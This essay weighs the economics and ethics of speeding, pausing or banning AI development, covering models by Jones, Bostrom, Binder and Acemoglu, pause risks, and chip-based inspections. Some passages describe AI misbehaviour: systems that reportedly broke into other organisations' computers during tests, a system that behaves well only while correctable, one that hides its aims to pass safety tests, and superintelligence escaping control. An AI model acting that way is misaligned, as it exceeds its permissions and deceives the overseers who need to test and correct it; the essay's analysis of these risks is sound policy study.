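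Second, faster growth gives governments less time to respond to inequality. If the two fortunes in the earlier example grew at 50 and 40 per cent a year instead of 10 and 8, one would be 2.5 times the size of the other after 13 years instead of fifty. A parliament that took ten years to agree on a tax would still be in time at the slower rates, but at the faster rates the larger fortune would already be about twice the size of the smaller.

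A slower path would give governments more time to put safeguards in place. But it would also give large AI companies more time to lobby for rules that small competitors cannot meet, and autocrats more time to build surveillance systems with the AI they already have.

Much would depend on who had to slow down. If only the leading laboratories stopped, open-weight developers might catch up in about four months, and dangerous abilities would spread along with useful ones. If everyone stopped, the leaders would keep their advantage, and the same few companies would own most of the chips when work resumed. If a government let only one approved project continue, the people running it could gain the exclusive access to powerful AI that Forethought warns about.

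## The case that slowing or stopping AI is safer

According to premise 7, the added risk of going fast is smaller than the harm from delay. People who want to slow or stop AI think the opposite, because advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control away from humanity, and they believe no benefit is worth hurrying towards that. Most of them welcome existing technology. Some argue that a society can become so rich that the next invention is no longer worth its risk, and others that AI is a far worse gamble than earlier inventions.

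### Growth as Russian roulette

Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, a paper whose final version appeared in 2016, worked out when a society should stop inventing things. Each generation in the model makes one choice. If it does research, its consumption c will probably rise by a share g, but there is a probability π that the new idea kills everyone. If it stops, consumption stays the same and nobody dies. Research is worthwhile if

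(1 − π) × u(c × (1 + g)) > u(c)

where u measures how good life is at a given level of consumption:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

As before, γ is risk aversion. Death has zero utility, so the constant ū must be large enough to make life better than death.

In the following example, γ is 2 and ū is 6. Each round of research raises consumption by 20 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster.

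| Consumption (today = 1) | Value of stopping | Value of one more round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.000 | 5.115 |
| 2 | 5.500 | 5.528 |
| 3 | 5.667 | 5.665 |

People take the risk while they are poor and refuse it once they are about 2.9 times as rich as today. Getting there takes six rounds, and they have a 94 per cent chance of surviving all six. If each round were ten times safer, they would keep taking the risk until they were about 28 times as rich as today.

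They stop because the value they place on their lives grows faster than their consumption. In the example, the value of a life rises from five times a person's consumption at the start to 17 times in the last row. In an earlier draft of *Life and Growth*, Jones (2010) asked readers to imagine eating sushi for breakfast when they already have it for lunch, dinner and a midnight snack. Such a person would gain more from extra days of life than from extra sushi.

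The result depends on γ. If γ is 1 or more, society eventually stops taking the risk. If γ is below 1 and the risk is small enough, each generation keeps taking it, and disaster is certain in the end when the risk is to all of humanity.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a γ above 1 also makes survival possible, but people become safer by spending on safety while technology keeps advancing. In the roulette model they can't spend on safety, so they can only stop advancing technology. Jones regarded this as a limitation. When he added research that saves lives, scientists moved into it as people got richer, and growth in consumption slowed, perhaps from 4 to 1 per cent a year, but never stopped. Applied to AI, that version is a stronger argument for moving researchers from making systems more capable to making them safer than for closing the laboratories.

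The model also assumes that stopping is perfectly safe. If a society that stopped still faced a 0.5 per cent risk of disaster in each round, it would continue until it was 5.7 times as rich, rather than 2.9 times. If the risk were 1 per cent whether the society stopped or continued, it would never have a reason to stop. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the comparison with roulette on similar grounds. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, because everyone alive will die of something if nothing changes.

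Jones's result is hard to apply to a world with both rich and poor people. Someone living on $2 a day could reasonably accept another round of risk that a well-off Swiss family would refuse, but if the disaster is global, both have to take the risk together. Rich countries that insist on stopping would be protecting what they already have partly at poor people's expense, unless they also paid for the transfers discussed earlier.

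### Drawing inventions from an urn

In 2019 Bostrom suggested another way to think about dangerous inventions, which he and van der Merwe describe in *How vulnerable is the world?* They compare human creativity to pulling balls out of a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been good for humanity, and the rest have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, but it does not know how to put a ball back.

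The fact that humanity has survived its past inventions is weak evidence that the next one will be safe. Even a thousand safe inventions would be compatible with a 0.3 per cent chance of disaster from each, because at that rate there would be a 5 per cent chance of all thousand being safe. The evidence is weaker still because, if an invention had caused such a disaster, there might be nobody left to observe it. New inventions may also be more dangerous than the plough or the printing press.

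Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make, from something like glass, metal and a battery. Deterrence would not protect such a world, because even if only one adult in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 6,000 people. Governments would have to ban common materials or watch everybody closely.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, that at some level of technology civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it is much better governed than it is now. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a forum post that reproduces his conclusion, names two gaps in government. States cannot reliably prevent a single person or small group from doing something terrible, and the world cannot reliably solve its most serious problems of cooperation.

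Bostrom preferred to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. He thought that permanently halting technological development would be impractical and a catastrophe in itself. His urn argument therefore supports holding back particular inventions, but only if someone can tell in advance which ones are likely to be black balls.

### Why AI in particular

Opponents of fast AI development think AI is one of the few cases in which people can tell that slowing a technology is safer. They argue that AI is more dangerous than existing risks, that making it safe takes time, and that losing control of it would be irreversible.

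Toby Ord's figures, given earlier, put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 10 per cent this century, and from everything else at a little under 0.08 per cent a year. Waiting ten years would therefore add slightly less than 0.8 percentage points of other risk. If the extra decade cut the risk from AI from 10 to 9 per cent, waiting would make humanity more likely to survive. Many specialists make similar guesses about the risk from AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 38 per cent of computer scientists saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, though about two thirds of respondents still thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

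The argument about time starts from the physicist Anthony Aguirre's claim that engineers grow AI more than they design it, which he makes in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay Keep The Future Human. Feedback can train a system to say acceptable things, but nobody has a method for making it reliably care about people. Aguirre compares such a system to a psychopath who knows the rules and follows them when it suits him. An AI system that understood its own training might behave well only until it no longer had to.

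Aguirre adds that safety features would not solve the social problems. A chatbot that refuses to help build a bomb can still replace millions of workers, because that use is permitted and profitable. He thinks humanity might adapt to such changes, "but only with much more time". His argument resembles the case in which safety work does not speed up when technology does, so faster technological progress makes a catastrophe more likely.

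In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Supporters of a slowdown cite these break-ins as evidence that developers cannot yet control what they build.

Competition makes it harder to take the necessary time. Aguirre sees four ways a race to build artificial general intelligence could end: somebody stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the racers destroy each other's ability to continue, or several of them reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) at about the same time. He expects the last two to be disastrous and thinks trying to win would probably lead to war, because a nuclear power that saw a rival about to disempower it would have every reason to attack first. Stopping the race is the only option left on his list. But the list omits less dramatic possibilities,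 such as progress stalling, or followers continuing to copy the leader a few months later, as open-model developers do now, so that nobody gains a decisive advantage.

One argument for delay is that superintelligence can still be built later, whereas losing control to a much more capable system may be permanent. If there were a 10 per cent chance that the first such system would escape control, and five more years of work would show whether it would, waiting would delay the benefits by five years in nine cases out of ten and prevent the loss of control in the tenth. Waiting is an easy choice for someone who counts future generations, but a harder one for someone who expects to die within those five years and would never receive the benefits.

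### A ban with no end date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the most extreme position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training rewards behaviour but does not determine what an AI system ends up wanting, so the system is likely to have strange preferences that humans do little to satisfy. In their view, a superintelligence would be able to satisfy those preferences itself and would use the Earth's matter and energy to do so. People would die because they were in the way, even if the system did not hate them.

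They therefore want a treaty that bans advanced AI everywhere, along with the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. In the book they suggest that nobody should own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

The treaty would last indefinitely, but as Bostrom notes, Yudkowsky and Soares appear to favour building superintelligence eventually. In material published alongside the book, they suggest using genetic engineering to produce exceptionally intelligent people who could work out how to build it safely. If the first of these children were born in 2035, they would not turn thirty until 2065.

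Yudkowsky and Soares's plan is closer to a very long pause than to stagnation, since it requires biology to keep advancing. Their reason for stopping is also very different from that of Jones's rich generation, which stops because it has enough. They want what superintelligence could provide, but think nobody alive knows how to get it.

They are nearly certain of disaster, while most AI researchers think it is far less likely. Current systems often do roughly what their developers intended, which is some evidence against such certainty, although a system that behaves well while people can correct it might not do so later. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent can still support a pause, but has more reason than they do to consider what harm a pause might cause.

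### Growth as the source of the danger

O'Neill and colleagues argue from post-growth economics, which says that rich countries should stop treating the growth of output as a goal and aim to meet everyone's needs within environmental limits. They argue that companies competing for profit and market share have strong incentives to neglect safety, and that an AI system developed to serve endless growth might pursue it at humanity's expense. If so, the search for growth, which the usual case for AI says will save people, would endanger them.

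They want AI to "satisfice", which means meeting several minimum standards at once rather than optimising any one goal to an extreme. They would prefer specialised tools that people control to agents that act on their own. Laboratories might become non-profits or part of an international institute like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

They also propose caps on the energy and computing power that AI uses, because greater efficiency may not reduce total use. If a new chip halves the energy each task needs but people run three times as many tasks, energy use rises by half. A cap would prevent this, and it would slow AI development without anyone having to decide which systems were dangerous.

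The argument about incentives is persuasive, since a company that delays a product for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. But ending the pursuit of profit would not end competition between states. The Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons and ran unsafe reactors even though it had no shareholders.

The claim about AI's goals is weaker. Developers do not train their systems to maximise national output. If they cannot reliably give a system any goal, they cannot reliably give it the goal of moderation either. Asking for less extreme behaviour might help, but somebody would still have to solve the technical problem that worries Aguirre.

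Post-growth writers mostly criticise growth in wealthy countries, so their position does not require Madagascar to stay poor. They believe that extra income adds little to well-being once people's needs are met, which is close to saying that γ is high. Like Jones's model, this implies that rich countries should be the first to refuse the gamble. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that artificial general intelligence might help to plan public services in a differently organised economy, but they mainly want institutions to change first, which could take decades.

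### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would be useful. If campaigners demand a pause, fail to get it and no disaster follows, governments may stop listening to them. A badly written law might create a lot of paperwork while doing little to improve safety.

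A pause could also move AI development to worse places. If it exempted national security, engineers might leave civilian companies for military projects that focus more on weapons and have less public oversight. If only some countries took part, development would continue in the others, or in secret. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) offers some reassurance, arguing that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and that an American rush could provoke the race Americans fear. But China's government could quickly change its plans if it saw the United States stop.

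Hardware and algorithms may also keep improving during the pause. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year through a three-year pause in training new models, developers would resume with 36 times as much computing power. They could then make years of progress in one jump, giving everyone else less time to adapt. Chip sales would probably slow if nobody could train larger models, although companies would still buy chips to run existing ones. A pause that also limited chip production would reduce this danger, but it would be much more expensive and harder to negotiate.

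A temporary stop could also become permanent. Bostrom compares humanity to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Each time the stop was due to end, those in charge might find a reason to wait a little longer. By the time they were old and wanted to hurry, younger people with longer to live might have replaced them.

Pauses in technology have not always been temporary. Biologists suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them under safety guidelines after a conference the following year. But Italy voted against nuclear power after the Chernobyl accident, closed its last reactors in 1990 and still has none in operation. The biologists had a narrow question to settle and wanted to return to work, whereas Italian voters had turned against the technology itself. Bostrom thinks a pause in AI would be more likely to become permanent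 if it grew out of similar public opposition.

These dangers depend on who does the pausing. Bostrom distinguishes three cases.

| Who pauses | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer, using up its lead | Needs no enforcement, and ends when a rival catches up | The lead may last only a few months |
| One government, by law | Can last longer | Military exemptions, bureaucracy and rules that outlive their purpose |
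| Many governments, by treaty | Could cover military projects as well | May become permanent, or require a powerful global enforcer |

He prefers a short pause late in development, when researchers can study the finished system. But Yudkowsky and Soares would expect such a system to be too dangerous to study. A pause that depends on the leading company's goodwill also gives the public no say in how much risk it faces.

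### The danger of enforcing a halt

A halt would need an enforcer, which is the most serious objection for anyone who fears stagnation because it entrenches power. The economist Bryan Caplan made the general case in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He observed that the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed course largely because their dictators died and the successors, who had seen richer and freer countries elsewhere, lost faith in the system. Under a world government, there would be no other countries to offer that comparison, and new technology might help the government choose loyal successors and watch for dissent. Caplan warned that fear of other catastrophes could persuade people to create such a government.

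Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He raised this to 25 per cent if the world came to have a single government, and lowered it to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall. He had no data for these figures, but they help to show how much the risk could depend on whether a world government forms. By these estimates, an AI treaty that made world government 4 percentage points more likely would add about 1 point to the risk of such a tyranny. The treaty would still be worth having if it cut the risk of extinction by several points, but one that could work only through a world government would have to do far more good to be worthwhile.

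In his writing on the urn, Bostrom illustrated how far enforcement might go by imagining everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that would alert officials to suspicious behaviour. The name is ironic, and he discussed the risk of abuse at length. A reader commenting on the forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that critics often misrepresent Bostrom, and says he thought mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious person could cause a pandemic that killed billions. Bostrom did, however, see the wider protection that surveillance and global governance could offer as a considerable reason to want them, and said this reason grows stronger as the vulnerable world hypothesis becomes more likely.

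Peter Thiel put the objection in religious terms in 2025, in an interview with *The New York Times* and a series of lectures in San Francisco. He suggested that the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about disaster and promising peace and safety. According to press reports of the lectures, he named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as the kind of people he had in mind. Caplan makes the same argument without the theology. Thiel invests in AI and co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces, so critics have asked whether his own companies are building the tools such a ruler would need.

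That criticism applies beyond Thiel. A government with obedient superintelligent AI could control people far more thoroughly than any inspectors enforcing a ban. Avoiding a treaty replaces the risk of tyranny by an enforcement agency with the risk of tyranny by whoever controls the most powerful AI.

### Inspecting large computing centres

At present, inspectors could enforce limits on AI by tracking specialised chips and visiting the largest sites, without watching what ordinary people do on their laptops or making them wear "freedom tags" that monitor them. A bioweapon might need only a small laboratory, but training the most advanced AI takes tens of thousands of these chips and as much electricity as a town uses. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply.

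Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a more elaborate scheme that would let the centres keep working. Chips would occasionally store a record of the model they were training, and inspectors would check a sample of chips to confirm that the records matched what the owner had declared.

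Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are unreliable. This is a good reason to base an agreement on chips and electricity, which inspectors can measure, rather than on the software's abilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for more than sixty years without becoming a world government. But it failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea expelled its inspectors and later tested a bomb.

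For a pause of a year or two, keeping inspections narrow would address most of the objection about tyranny. The inspections would affect a few companies and governments, and inspectors would not need to know what anyone says or believes. An agreement could also set an end date that governments could extend only by voting again, which would make it harder for a temporary stop to become permanent by default.

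A longer ban would be much harder to keep narrow. If algorithms continue to become three times as efficient each year, developers will need only a third as many chips each year to train an equally capable model. A treaty that initially required inspections of sites with 10,000 chips would have to cover sites with about 41 after five years to enforce the same limit. Progress would probably slow during a ban because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. At half the usual pace, the threshold would fall to about 41 chips after ten years, and inspectors would then be visiting universities and medium-sized companies.

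Yudkowsky and Soares deal with this by starting with a very low limit and banning research into better algorithms. That research needs little more than a computer and some mathematics, so an agency would have to decide what scientists may study and publish, and find out who was disobeying. It could do this without wearable cameras, but its authority would be uncomfortably close to the kind that could make stagnation permanent, particularly if it lasted forty years and the governments running it exempted their own laboratories.

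## Models that weigh the cost of delay against the risk of AI

A pause in AI is worthwhile if the added safety outweighs the harm people suffer while they wait. According to premise 7, it usually doesn't. Philosophers and economists have built models to check this, and their answers range from launching superintelligence today to waiting more than 800 years. The answers differ mainly because the models rest on different assumptions about whose losses count and how quickly researchers can make AI safer.

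### A small cut in risk against a long delay

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that delaying space settlement is an enormous loss if possible future people count. By the lower of his estimates, each second before humanity settles our local supercluster of galaxies forfeits more than ten trillion potential human lives. He still put caution ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades.

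Suppose the future will be equally valuable in each of the next T years. A delay of d years then loses a fraction d/T of the total, and a cut in extinction risk of Δp saves a fraction Δp. The delay is worth accepting if

Δp > d/T

If T is a billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point justifies a delay of 10 million years. A ten-year pause would be justified if it lowered that risk by just one in 100 million.

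This comparison assumes that waiting is safe. On Ord's figures, dangers other than AI add about 0.8 percentage points of existential risk over a ten-year wait, which is 800,000 times the loss from the delay itself. On an impersonal view, then, the only serious dangers of a pause are that something else destroys humanity in the meantime or that the pause never ends.

### When to stop waiting

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed these other dangers against the risk from AI itself. Let δ be the yearly risk from everything else and p the chance that superintelligence destroys humanity when somebody launches it. A safe launch ends the other dangers. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

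e^(−δt) × (1 − p)

where t is the length of the wait. It makes sense to keep waiting as long as safety work lowers p by more each year than the other dangers add. If p falls at a steady rate r, the best time to launch is when

p = δ / (δ + r)

Suppose the risk from AI starts at 10 per cent and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, so that r is about 0.105. With δ at 0.08 per cent, the best time to launch is after 25 years, when the risk has fallen to about 0.75 per cent. With δ at 0.01 per cent, the best wait is 44 years. If δ is 0.08 per cent but safety work cuts the risk by only 2 per cent a year, the best wait is 48 years, and the risk at launch is still nearly 4 per cent. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent.

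The forum post *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* gives the simpler rule that delay lowers total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks. This rule leaves out how fast safety research progresses. If AI carried a 50 per cent risk that no research could reduce, waiting would only add other risks to it.

Binder also warned that selfish people would accept bigger risks, so sharing safety techniques might not always help. For example, a ruler might be willing to launch a system with a 20 per cent risk but not one with a 40 per cent risk. Researchers who cut the risk from 40 to 20 per cent would then cause a launch that would not otherwise have happened.

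### What people alive today could gain

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of his analysis. The main danger of waiting is then that people will die of ordinary causes, which is far more likely than extinction.

He assumes that the average person has about 40 years left to live. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

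(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means x can be as high as 97 per cent. If superintelligence would extend the average remaining life only to 60 years, the same calculation is

(1 − x) × 60 > 40

and the cut-off falls to 33 per cent. Better lives raise both figures. If each year after the launch is twice as good as a year now, the cut-offs are 98.6 and 66.7 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure also gives a year in the distant future the same weight as next year. When Bostrom discounts later years by 3 per cent annually, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about 33 years and 40 years are worth about 18. His formula then gives a cut-off of 44 per cent. That is still far above most researchers' estimates of the risk, but both figures come from comparing launching now with never launching, which hardly anyone who wants a pause is asking for.

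### How long to wait

Bostrom therefore adds the option of launching later, after more safety work. People die at a constant rate m₀ before the launch (2.5 per cent a year) and m₁ after it (0.07 per cent). The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

This is nearly the same as Binder's formula, with ordinary deaths in place of extinction from other causes. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, people should launch when the risk falls to 19 per cent, compared with 0.75 per cent in Binder's model. Starting from a risk of 50 per cent, they would wait about nine years instead of forty.

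The table gives Bostrom's best waiting times when every year of life counts equally.

| Yearly cut in AI risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
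| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A short wait is best when safety research goes very well, because the work is soon done, or very badly, because waiting achieves little. A long wait is best when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but real.

Bostrom then changes how much life-years are worth. Here the starting risk is 50 per cent throughout.

| How life-years count | No safety progress | 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
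|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | Launch now | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Discounted by 3% a year | Never launch | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Discounted, and life after AI twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| As in the row above, with extra years worth less in a longer life | Launch now | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

The last row reflects people's reluctance to accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once. Bostrom measures this reluctance with a γ of 0.26, which he takes from health economics. Someone with that γ would accept the coin toss only if winning multiplied their remaining years by more than 2.5. The γ in the growth models is a different parameter, which applies to consumption.

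These changes hardly matter when safety progress is fast, but when it is slow they can turn an immediate launch into a wait of decades. Nobody knows how fast safety progress will be, so the tables are most useful for showing what someone has to believe to favour haste.

The assumed death rate is also too high for short pauses. Bostrom says 170,000 people die each day, which is roughly 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. His model uses 2.5 per cent because it spreads deaths evenly over time, although most come in old age. At an AI risk of 10 per cent, a one-year pause in his model has to cut the risk by 2.2 percentage points to be worthwhile. The threshold is 0.6 points with the real death rate, and 0.07 points on Binder's impersonal view.

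### A pause at the end of development

Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once researchers have a system capable of superintelligence that they have not yet released, because they can study the system itself and use it in their work. He divides the time after that point into a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several years of slower progress, and an indefinite period with very little.

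In his model, about 2.5 per cent of people die during a year's delay, whenever it comes. If the risk is 20 per cent, an early year of delay that cuts it by a tenth raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 per cent, which only just makes up for the deaths, while a late year that cuts it by nine tenths raises the chance to 98 per cent.

The best late pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years. Hurrying through the earlier stage can be worthwhile if it means sooner reaching the point where safety research becomes productive. Bostrom summarises this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, where AI would normally take five years to arrive, the best time to launch is after 1.3 years.

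He also lets researchers test the finished system. At first they know only that its risk is one of seven values between 1 and 99 per cent, all equally likely. They run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing equals its remaining risk. By the first test, their average estimate of the risk has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent. It drops to 24 per cent if the system passes and rises to 64 per cent if it fails. Developers should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

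The tests work only if dangerous systems tend to fail them. If a system could hide its aims until release, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, rushing to build it and then relying on tests would be the worst plan available. Bostrom's strategy also requires developers to stop just when they have the most to gain from continuing.

Conditions may also change during the pause. If nearly finished AI made wars or engineered diseases more likely, a shorter pause would be better. A breakthrough against ageing would favour a longer one. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year wait would harm them no more than a wait of under ten years does now.

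### Priority for the poor and the sick

In Bostrom's formula, the best launch date for a person depends on how long they have left to live. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, someone with 40 years left should prefer to wait about nine years, someone with 60 should prefer nearly 13, and someone with five should want an immediate launch.

Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that giving such people priority shortens the best timeline for launching AI, because poor and unhappy people have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. Old and sick people also may die before the odds improve.

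Bostrom points out that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though they are younger, because they tend to die earlier. Their youth is therefore not a reason for them to favour a longer wait.

It is less obvious that old people are worse off than young ones. A 75-year-old has few years left but has already had a long life. Bostrom rejects the view that a life is complete at around seventy and later years add little. That view would give the young priority and make the best timeline much longer. He argues that people tire of life in old age mainly when they are ill or lonely, and he expects AI to cure the illness. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

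The argument from poverty is weaker than the one from illness because it depends on premise 5. Suppose superintelligence extended lives to 1,400 years for only one poor person in a hundred and did nothing for the rest. The average would rise from 40 years to about 54, and the highest acceptable risk for poor people as a group would fall from 97 to 25 per cent. Cash transfers would also weaken poor people's reason to gamble by improving their lives while they waited, an alternative that someone dying of cancer doesn't have.

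### What critics say about Bostrom's model

Critics who replied to the paper online objected first to its comparison with surgery. A patient decides about her own operation, but whoever launches superintelligence decides for eight billion people, most of whom have not been asked. The critics also argued that a count of life-years leaves out things people care about. People may want to live in a world they can understand, or want their children to outlive them, and many don't want to live for a thousand years.

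Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, and said he was examining one part of a fuller moral view. His paper considers love for relatives, but he thinks its effects roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren may want AI sooner to save their grandparents. This is a reasonable answer about people's interests, but it doesn't address consent, because a gamble being good for someone doesn't give anyone else the right to make it for them.

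Other critics said that leaving out future people decides the answer in advance. A fairly small concern for them changes the result a great deal. One critic supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all later generations. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, that assumption lengthens the wait from about 9 years to nearly 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 19 to about 6 per cent.

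Bostrom replied that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live, and that his earlier papers had already explored the impersonal view. He is probably right about governments, but spending little on the distant future is very different from being indifferent to whether there is one.

A third objection builds on a footnote in the paper, under which the risk can also be read as the share of people who die. The 97 per cent cut-off would then apply equally to a plan that was certain to kill 97 per cent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that the cut-off shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that his later models include other factors. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the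 same.

Critics also objected that the assumed life extension of 1,400 years looks arbitrary, and that ordinary biotechnology might extend lives without superintelligence. Cryonics might let some people wait for a safer launch. Bostrom accepts that progress on either would be a reason to wait longer, but he thinks social obstacles will keep cryonics rare. He tests the effect of a sudden fall in death rates but doesn't estimate how likely one is, so his main results are of little use for judging a world where other medicine is advancing quickly.

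The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. If a small group used AI to enslave everyone else for centuries, long lives would make things worse. This matters to anyone who favours AI as a remedy for entrenched power, because the same technology would determine how long both the victims and their rulers lived.

Bostrom writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", but it does show that people die as a result of delay.

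### Growth, γ and saving lives

Jones updated his Russian roulette model for AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). AI makes consumption grow at rate g, but each year of using it carries a probability δ of human extinction. Society chooses how long to run AI before switching it off for good. It should stop when

value of a year of life / a year's consumption = g/δ

Suppose AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, so g/δ is 10, and suppose a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. How long society should run AI then depends almost entirely on γ.

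| γ | Years of running AI | Consumption at the end (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, g/δ would be 5, and society should not start at all, whatever γ is.

A γ above 1 puts an upper limit on well-being, so even infinite wealth would justify a one-off risk of at most 14 per cent when γ is 2. At the same γ, someone who consumes half as much would want AI to run for about 11 years instead of 4.5.

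Jones found that society should tolerate much more extinction risk if AI also saves lives. Suppose AI halves the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, and people discount the future by 1 per cent a year. The discounted length of a life rises from 50 years to about 67, so a one-off extinction risk of up to 25 per cent is acceptable even if nobody gets any richer. In these growth models, high risk aversion (γ) is therefore a strong argument against risking extinction for more consumption, but only a weak one when the benefit is longer lives.

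For people who have very little, cheaper goods would therefore justify some risk from AI, but preventing deaths from malaria would justify much more. A pause that exempted medical AI would keep some of these benefits, though perhaps not those that need superintelligence.

### Paying to lower the risk

Besides waiting, society can spend money to make AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones compared AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output in response to a disease that threatened to kill around 0.3 per cent of its people. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

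American officials typically value preventing one death at around $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. Jones concluded that most versions of his model would justify spending at least 1 per cent of output each year, and often much more, on reducing AI risk, even with no weight on future generations. One per cent of output in the United States is roughly $300 billion a year.

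Most of the money would be wasted if safety research had little use for more staff and chips, but if the money did help, it would be worth more than a pause alone. In Bostrom's basic model, a society that starts with a 20 per cent risk and cuts it by a tenth each year should wait eight months and launch at a 19 per cent risk. If extra funding raised the yearly cut to a half, the society should wait 2.6 years and launch at 3.4 per cent.

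Companies and governments could fund this work without slowing AI down, so it appeals to people on both sides of premise 7. But the work would also weaken the case for launching early, because each extra year of waiting would achieve more.

### Learning before scaling up

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model how quickly society should adopt a new technology when it learns only gradually whether the technology is dangerous. If it proves harmful, people may be unable to stop using it where they have already adopted it. The best policy in the model is to adopt it slowly at first and speed up as evidence of safety accumulates.

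Acemoglu and Lensman think that regulators should treat industries differently, because a disaster would cost more in some than in others. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a technology is dangerous, a year's study would show whether it is, and an industry would gain $5 billion a year from using it. If a disaster in that industry would cost $20 billion, adopting now risks $2 billion on average, which is less than the gain, so the industry should go ahead. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, adopting now risks $10 billion on average, so the industry should wait.

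They also found that when the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, faster progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly. Private firms will tend to adopt it too fast because others bear much of the harm.

Their model assumes that society learns only by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add learning by doing, since some side effects show up only when a technology is in wide use. A regulator usually knows less than the company and cannot be sure how it will behave. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the policy with the best guaranteed result is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far a company can expand a technology in each period and changes the cap as new evidence comes in.

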